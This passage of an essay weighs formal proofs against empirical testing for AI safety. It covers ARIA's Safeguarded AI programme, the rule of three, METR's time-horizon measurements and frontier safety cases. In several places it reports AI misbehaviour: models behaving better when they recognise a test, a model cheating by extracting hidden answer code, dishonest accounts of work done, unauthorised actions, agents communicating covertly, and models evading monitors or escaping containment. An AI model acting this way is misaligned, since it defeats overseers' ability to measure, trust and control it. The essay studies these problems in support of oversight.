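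### Data about the world

Even a perfect set of physical laws wouldn't be enough, because predictions also require data about the current state of the world. Dickson argues that predicting exactly whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Measuring them is just as hard. Google researchers spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, and the result took up 1.4 petabytes.

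Ammann replies that only exact predictions require complete data. To show that a virus can't infect people, she argues, it would be enough to check that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. Because this test is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It would still require accurate models of how proteins interact, and it covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, in which somebody inserts DNA directly into a human cell.

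Omohundro had a simpler proposal for the machines that make DNA. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. Hatfield-Dodds had read Omohundro's paper with Tegmark as asking for a proof that each sequence is safe for humans, and thought this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". In a comment on Ammann's response, Omohundro said that he and Tegmark had never proposed that. Checking a sequence against a list is easy to specify and doesn't require a model of the human body. The proof doesn't cover the board's judgement that the listed sequences are safe, which must rest on what biologists have observed.

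Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells, which people must infer from data. So even if formal analysis can show what follows from a world model, much of the model's content has to come from observation.

### Writing down what matters

Even with a perfect world model, premise 4 would remain a problem. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the specification would need an extremely detailed world model. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read a large network's beliefs.

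People can often write a rule that matches their judgement in ordinary cases, but an AI system may find unusual ways to satisfy it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The cart satisfies its specification if it never leaves the storeroom, or if it stops in front of a fire exit and stays there. People can add rules to exclude such cases, but only the cases they have thought of. Researchers have also tried to learn specifications from examples of human behaviour, but many different sets of preferences would produce the same behaviour, so in most cases even unlimited data wouldn't single out the right one.

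In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits as well as practical ones. One result is that even a simplified form of checking meaning is NP-complete. As with neural network verification, NP-completeness doesn't rule out success in particular cases.

Specifications can be easier to write if people choose carefully what to specify. Nobody can formally define what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image, but "the car must not hit anyone" is much easier to formalise, given a model of the road. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend specifying the safety of a whole system even when nobody can specify what each part should do. They also list narrower properties that people could specify soon, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials. Ammann adds that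 the approach only has to identify states that a system must avoid in a particular setting, rather than capture everything people value.

A clever system might also satisfy its specification while hiding something harmful in its answer, such as a coded message to another AI system. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. This would work for a sum, but most useful tasks have many acceptable answers. For those, she suggests limiting how much information the system could convey through its choice of answer. One reader asked what fraction of economically valuable work could meet such conditions, and Ammann replied without giving an estimate.

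### Whether the difficulty has only moved

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds accepts that formal methods are useful. His broader objection is that people who use a world model, specification and verifier haven't solved the problem but have "just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He also argues that large networks are far too big for verification tools. Ammann largely accepts this, since the framework checks a network's outputs and not its weights.

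Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Moving the difficulty can be an improvement. Nobody could read the weights of the network that drives the cart, but a hospital manager could read the three assumptions, measure the brakes and notice that people could step out of a doorway at close range. For a chatbot, this achieves little, because nobody can write down the assumptions. Ammann agrees that formally specifying safety for chatbots seems intractable. She also excludes problems that depend heavily on what individual people do, and considers the approach better suited to electrical grids and supply chains.

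In his comment on her response, Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates use well-understood, closed settings to argue that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. He called the proposals "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another reader thought this unfair, because the framework was less than a year old and ARIA and others were funding many projects that should serve as tests. Ammann argues that the approach is important because secure infrastructure would limit the damage that dangerous AI systems, or people using them, could do. This goal is reasonable, but much more modest than the claim that proof is the only path to controlled AGI.

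Omohundro argued in defence that systems without a safety proof are very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI will find and exploit every weakness. If he is right, proofs are necessary. Hatfield-Dodds objects that they are not sufficient, and both claims could be true.

Ammann's main protection against a faulty world model is a runtime monitor, a program that compares what happens with what the model allows. If the two disagree, the system switches to a more cautious way of operating. Hatfield-Dodds thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless for anyone who really believed they had a guarantee. That doesn't follow, because the guarantee applies only if the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is.

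A monitor has to detect the problem before it causes harm. Suppose a wet floor halves the cart's braking, so that it slows by only 1 metre per second every second. At a speed of 2 metres per second, the cart now takes 2.5 seconds and 3 metres to stop, and a person can move 5 metres towards it in that time. Together they could close 8 metres, but the sensor's range is only 6. A monitor that measures the braking at every routine stop could notice the change and lower the speed limit. But if the cart first brakes on the wet floor because somebody is coming, the monitor will detect the weaker braking too late. Switching to the backup wouldn't help either, because it depends on the same brakes.

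The cart's designers have replaced many test encounters with a calculation, but they have also added continuous monitoring to check whether the calculation's assumptions hold. Monitoring is a form of observation, so the framework reduces the need for testing but still requires observation.

People also need to know that a proof applies to the machine they are using. Dickson notes that a buyer can't easily check every circuit for defects or hidden changes, and that a user of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine at all. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods for linking a proof to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, so such a link is only as reliable as the model of the device.

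### How much AI can help

Building world models and proofs takes a lot of skilled work, and advocates expect AI to do much of it. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help people find proofs, but he saw little sign that it would help as much with models and specifications, which he thought were most of the difficulty. He argued that if only an AI system far beyond human ability could build them, the help would come too late. Ammann replied that AI assistants could already suggest parts of a model or find counterexamples to a draft specification, with people checking the results.

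The clearest progress since then has been in proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, describes a large set of tests in which language models received a formal specification and had to write a program and a proof that the program met the specification. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one verification language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. People don't have to trust the AI, because a proof checker can confirm its work. But the models didn't have to write the specifications, and a checker can't determine whether a specification describes what people want or whether a world model matches the world, so these results leave most of Dickson's argument intact.

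### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (2024), which set out the programme's starting beliefs, stated that testing would not be reliable enough to certify powerful AI. It also predicted that people would eventually be able to build auditable models that comprehensively capture "the physical phenomena and social affordances that underpin human flourishing".

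Dalrymple directed the programme, which initially had three parts. One group of researchers would develop mathematical tools for writing world models and checking proofs. A single organisation would receive £18 million to develop AI systems that could use the tools. Other teams would apply the results to physical systems such as energy networks. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade the world to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

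In 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million grant shortly before applications closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published that November, Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected that many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would soon appear anyway, and he thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have chosen no winner. ARIA moved the money to the mathematical tools.

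ARIA later also dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the demonstrations were meant to give developers a much safer alternative to releasing powerful AI through general chat services. That plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, a hypothesis ARIA considers falsified.

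Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026 in a programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. She wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. The new aim is for large numbers of AI agents to build and verify critical software and, later, physical control systems. She expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, the specifications and assumptions will become the main things people have to trust, so the programme also funds tools that help people examine them. The thesis includes runtime monitoring as an extra layer of defence. It still describes showing that a proof belongs to a particular system as an unsolved problem.

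These changes are better evidence about the original strategy than about the original technical claim. ARIA gave up on persuading the world to adopt gatekeepers in time, but it did not report that researchers had tried and failed to build good enough world models of physical systems. The first round of physical projects continued. In one, on pharmaceutical supply chains, researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how the chains work. But ARIA dropped the second round, which would have tested more of these ideas, so the programme hasn't shown that such models can support strong guarantees either.

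The new focus also makes the world model much easier to build. ARIA's call for proposals, published the same month with £20 million of funding, concerns attacks made by "sending bits through wires". ARIA argues that such attacks are bounded and that people could in principle describe them completely. The call excludes attackers who deceive staff, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers or measure a device's physical emissions. ARIA estimates that the attacks it covers account for 30–40% of the global cost of cyberattacks.

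Under the call, "blue teams" spend six weeks building a software component and producing machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. An independent "red team", which can watch the work throughout, then spends a week attacking the result. In the eighth week, the blue teams study the red team's report and choose their next target. ARIA gives three reasons for attacking verified software: the specification may be incomplete, the description of what attackers can do may omit a real method, and the trusted base may include false assumptions. The WPA2 proof failed to protect users for the second reason, or something close to it, since its model left out a step that attackers could exploit.

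By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, with goals ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Under the call, the first projects were to start on 1 September, so the first red-team attacks were not due until mid-October. If the verified components withstand those attacks, that will be evidence that AI can make strong proofs about software affordable. It will be much weaker evidence for the 2024 claim about physical and social systems, because nobody can describe the surroundings of those systems nearly as completely.

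## What observation can and cannot establish

The safety proof for the hospital cart relied on measurements of its brakes and sensor, and people trust most compilers and chips because they have worked well so far. Such observations, like proofs, leave things out. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the best-known account of this limit around 1970, when he wrote that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none.

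The faulty version of SUM supports his point, since it passes every test in which B is 0. But many people would accept a program that fails very rarely, and statistical methods can use a record of successful tests to set an upper limit on how often the program fails.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a proportion p of its inputs, and testers draw n inputs independently from the same population. Each input passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a perfect record would take extraordinary luck. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect record has only a 5% chance:

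(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians use the rule of three to put a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate of a system that has passed every test. The bound is about 1% after 300 tests and 0.1% after 3,000. The 95% describes how reliable the method is. A system whose failure rate exceeds the bound would have less than a 5% chance of passing all the tests. The probability that a particular system's failure rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what people knew about the system beforehand.

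A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so testers need almost 60% more trials to support the same claim. If the developers fix the fault, they have a new system, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

This calculation doesn't depend on the number of weights, which gives sampling a great advantage over the verifiers described earlier. With 10,000 random inputs, testers can estimate a network's error rate to within about one percentage point, whether the network has a thousand weights or a trillion, and they don't need to understand how it works.

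The people or programs that grade the system's outputs need to recognise its failures. If they catch only a proportion s of the failures, the bound becomes 3/(s × n), so graders who notice one failure in ten make the bound ten times as high. Checking whether a list has been sorted correctly is easy, but checking whether medical advice is harmful is much harder, and then s may be unknown too.

### When failures must be extremely rare

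By the rule of three, showing that a system fails on at most one input in a billion takes about 3 billion tests without a failure. For a system that runs continuously, engineers count hours instead. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the acceptable failure rate for safety-critical tasks at about 10⁻⁸ per hour, which he considers impossible with present AI components. Even if a system achieved that rate, demonstrating it by testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, which is about 34,000 years for one copy or 34 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

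Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about life-critical software, such as aircraft controls, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered whether testers could reduce testing by extrapolating from the falling failure rate as programmers find and fix bugs, but they showed that this too takes an excessive amount of testing when the required failure rate is so low.

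The other approach is to have separate teams write the same program and use the majority output. Suppose three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently of one another. The probability that at least two fail in the same hour is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a thousand machines could test each version sufficiently in under two weeks. But if the teams misread the requirements in the same way, and this makes two versions fail together once in 100 million hours, the combined system fails about 30 times as often as calculated. Testers would need hundreds of millions of hours to rule this out. Experiments had already shown that separately written versions tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody could confirm independence by experiment at such low failure rates, and that the arguments for assuming it were too weak.

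AI developers face a similar problem when they combine safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can still prevent or limit harm. Extra layers can help even when they aren't independent. But without evidence that the layers fail independently, developers can't multiply the failure rates to estimate the chance that every layer fails. A model capable enough to escape an isolated environment, for example, may also be better at evading a monitor.

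Mechanistic estimates might one day give the probability of events too rare to sample, but so far they have worked mainly on random networks. Few people expect a chatbot to fail as rarely as aviation standards require. For failure rates of about one in a thousand, it is feasible to run enough tests, and choosing the right ones is harder.

### Tests that don't resemble use

The rule of three assumes that the test inputs come from the same population as the inputs in use. Suppose a chatbot always fails on one kind of request, which makes up one in 10,000 of the inputs that testers draw from. 3,000 random tests have a 74% chance of including no such request, in which case the testers correctly report a failure rate below 0.1%. If the request later grows to one in ten inputs, the same chatbot fails 10% of the time, a hundred times the reported bound.

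Attackers cause this kind of change on purpose. Josiah Dykstra points out in *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) that defenders have to worry about the whole system, whereas an attacker needs only one way in. Average performance on random inputs is therefore poor evidence of security. Developers also use red teams, which are people or AI systems that deliberately search for failures. Red teams find far more failures than random tests do, but as Kang and Kim pointed out, an unsuccessful search doesn't establish safety.

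Testing a system in real use makes the inputs more realistic. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on its own for long periods. Even in limited, monitored use by employees, the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. OpenAI developed new tests from these failures. It also developed a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions, because each action can look acceptable when the outcome is not.

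OpenAI then put the model back into some of the situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But the model may behave differently in a replay, because its outputs are partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. The situations also came from failures that OpenAI already knew about.

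OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and it recommends releasing models in stages, with monitoring and the ability to stop. Staged release lets developers observe a sample of actual use, but it exposes people to whatever the tests missed. It also works badly for failures that would be intolerable even once. Dalrymple and colleagues' objection that powerful AI may change its own surroundings applies to staged release too, because conditions in the last stage may not resemble those in the first.

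### Systems that recognise a test

In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Language models can behave differently in tests without anyone programming them to. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it may be in a test. They usually measure it by how often the model mentions this possibility in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

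In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, published a study of covert actions, in which a model secretly does something it shouldn't. During an experimental OpenAI training run that aimed to improve abilities and included no safety training, the rate of evaluation awareness, or how often the model recognised that it was being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to act covertly. Both models then acted covertly less often, but evaluation awareness rose from 2.3% to 4.5% in o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% in o4-mini. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

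To check whether this recognition mattered, the researchers removed remarks such as "This might be an alignment test" from the models' reasoning or inserted them. These edits changed how often the models acted covertly. Researchers writing on OpenAI's alignment blog also report that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of behavioral tests.

Running more tests doesn't correct for a model's ability to recognise them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it doesn't recognise as tests, and never in those it does. If it recognises half the tests, testers will measure a rate of 1%. If it recognises 95% of them, testers will measure 0.1%, and more tests will only make them more confident in that underestimate.

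The awareness figures count only what a model writes, so they miss any case in which the model responds to signs of a test without mentioning them. A model may also mention a test and then behave as it would have anyway. The 20.6% therefore doesn't measure the share of test results that were misleading.

Mathematically, evaluation awareness is another mismatch between tests and use. The weights compute the same function in both settings, but test inputs contain clues that real inputs lack. This mismatch is worse than an ordinary one because training can reward a model for exploiting the clues. Tests built from records of real work should contain fewer clues, which is another reason to use replays like OpenAI's.

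Another check is to read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is holding back. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, describes doing this for GPT-5 in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Another AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR decide that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR's interpretation of its tests therefore depended on the written reasoning being informative and OpenAI's answers being accurate.

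### One set of runs, three results

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person takes. METR runs a model on software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve of the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the probability is one half. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks.

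In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different time horizons from the same runs, depending on how it scored cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. The model cheated often, and in one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because this removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

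METR considers none of these figures robust. When a model cheats on a task, the result doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Repeating the runs would narrow the intervals, but how to score cheating would still depend on what people want to know. The wider difficulty, as with premise 4, is that a test needs a precise rule for success just as a proof needs a specification, and either can be wrong.

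METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That judgement may well be sound, but METR inferred it from other scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI abilities, not from its own measurements.

Besides cheating, a shortage of hard tasks makes AI performance difficult to measure. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and others that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. If a model solved all of them, its results would fit any sufficiently long horizon equally well. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported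 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Critics also question what the horizon implies about ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites differences between METR's tasks and ordinary work that METR acknowledges. A program can score every task, none involves other agents, and few penalize a mistake or require careful use of a limited resource. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI. He finds that the length of real research tasks that models could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. These data are closer to what people care about, though they may depend on which jobs employees choose to give the models. Neither critic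 shows that METR measured performance on its own tasks incorrectly.

An absence of bad behaviour is even harder to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, because OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents. If later models appear to misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, since the models may have learned to avoid detection. Suppose a well-behaved model always passes monitoring and a deceptive one passes 90% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should conclude after a pass that the probability of the model being well-behaved is only about 53%. A pass is strong evidence of good behaviour only if a deceptive model would probably have failed.

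METR also depended on OpenAI for access. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. By contrast, a sceptic who has a proof that a program can check doesn't need to trust whoever produced it.

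### What nobody thought to specify

People have to write a specification before they can prove anything, but they can recognise an unexpected problem when they see it. For example, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, August 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating.

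Testing quickly reveals common faults, whatever their cause. If a fault affects 1% of uses, 500 random trials have a 99% chance of triggering it. Testers don't need a theory of the fault or a world model. A run on the real machine also includes the compiler, the chip and the rounding, which a proof might have described wrongly. Once people know about a fault, they can add it to a specification or a set of tests, as OpenAI did after its employees' experience with the long-running model.

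Tests can also justify stopping a release, even if passing them would not have justified going ahead. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more often dishonest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and tended to push ahead without asking permission. Nobody has a formula for honesty that a verifier could check across all conversations, but people could compare the two models on the same tests and see that the newer one was worse.

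### How developers judge their models

When developers release a leading model, they usually publish a system card, a report on how they tested its abilities and behavior and what safeguards they added. Many also specify in a policy which abilities would require stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes evaluations during training and before and after deployment.

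The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before the company deploys a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability. At the "Critical" level, it also requires them during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. They use test scores, but people have to decide what the scores imply and how much risk is acceptable.

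Some researchers want developers to set out this reasoning in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

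In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

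The guidelines cover how developers train, contain and monitor a model. They apply to this stage of training and not to deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains. Under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that would block further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its reasoning. A monitoring system should alert a person to dangerous behaviour and be able to pause the run automatically.

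Before the run can go ahead, people have to challenge the argument. According to a Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent with an independent assessment of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. This resembles the social process that De Millo and colleagues thought made mathematical proofs trustworthy, although everyone involved works for the company that wants to train the model. OpenAI also wants auditors to have enough access to check the claims.

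A safety case of this kind combines measurements with arguments about what they imply:

| Claim | What people can measure | What they have to argue |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Its scores on relevant tasks | The tests brought out its full ability, and the threshold is in the right place |
| The model behaves acceptably | How often it misbehaves in tests | It will behave similarly in use |
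| The model cannot escape | Whether red teams and other models get out | Later models will not find a way that these missed |
| Monitors will catch misbehaviour | The share of known kinds that they catch | They will also catch unfamiliar kinds |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | How often known problems occur | The list of risks is complete enough, and the benefits justify what remains |

Formal analysis could strengthen some of these arguments. For example, a proof about the software that isolates a model could cover every program the model might run inside it, as long as the components the proof assumes to be correct are in fact correct. The proof could not determine what level of risk is acceptable. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's list but worries about safety cases that rely on listing risks, and he doubts that even the full set of measures would be enough for a sufficiently advanced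 system.

OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders examine its claims. In November 2026, it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz reports that six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. They will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, by examining four claims:

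1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and red teams do not bring out such behaviour.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Apollo can investigate the second and third claims largely by running models and searching records. For the first claim, it can examine training data, but it also needs an argument about which behaviour that training would encourage. The fourth claim concerns attempts that may never have happened, so experiments with deliberately created examples can support it only if real attempts would leave similar traces. The other evidence depends heavily on this claim, because clean test results and records mean little if the assessors couldn't have detected an attempt.
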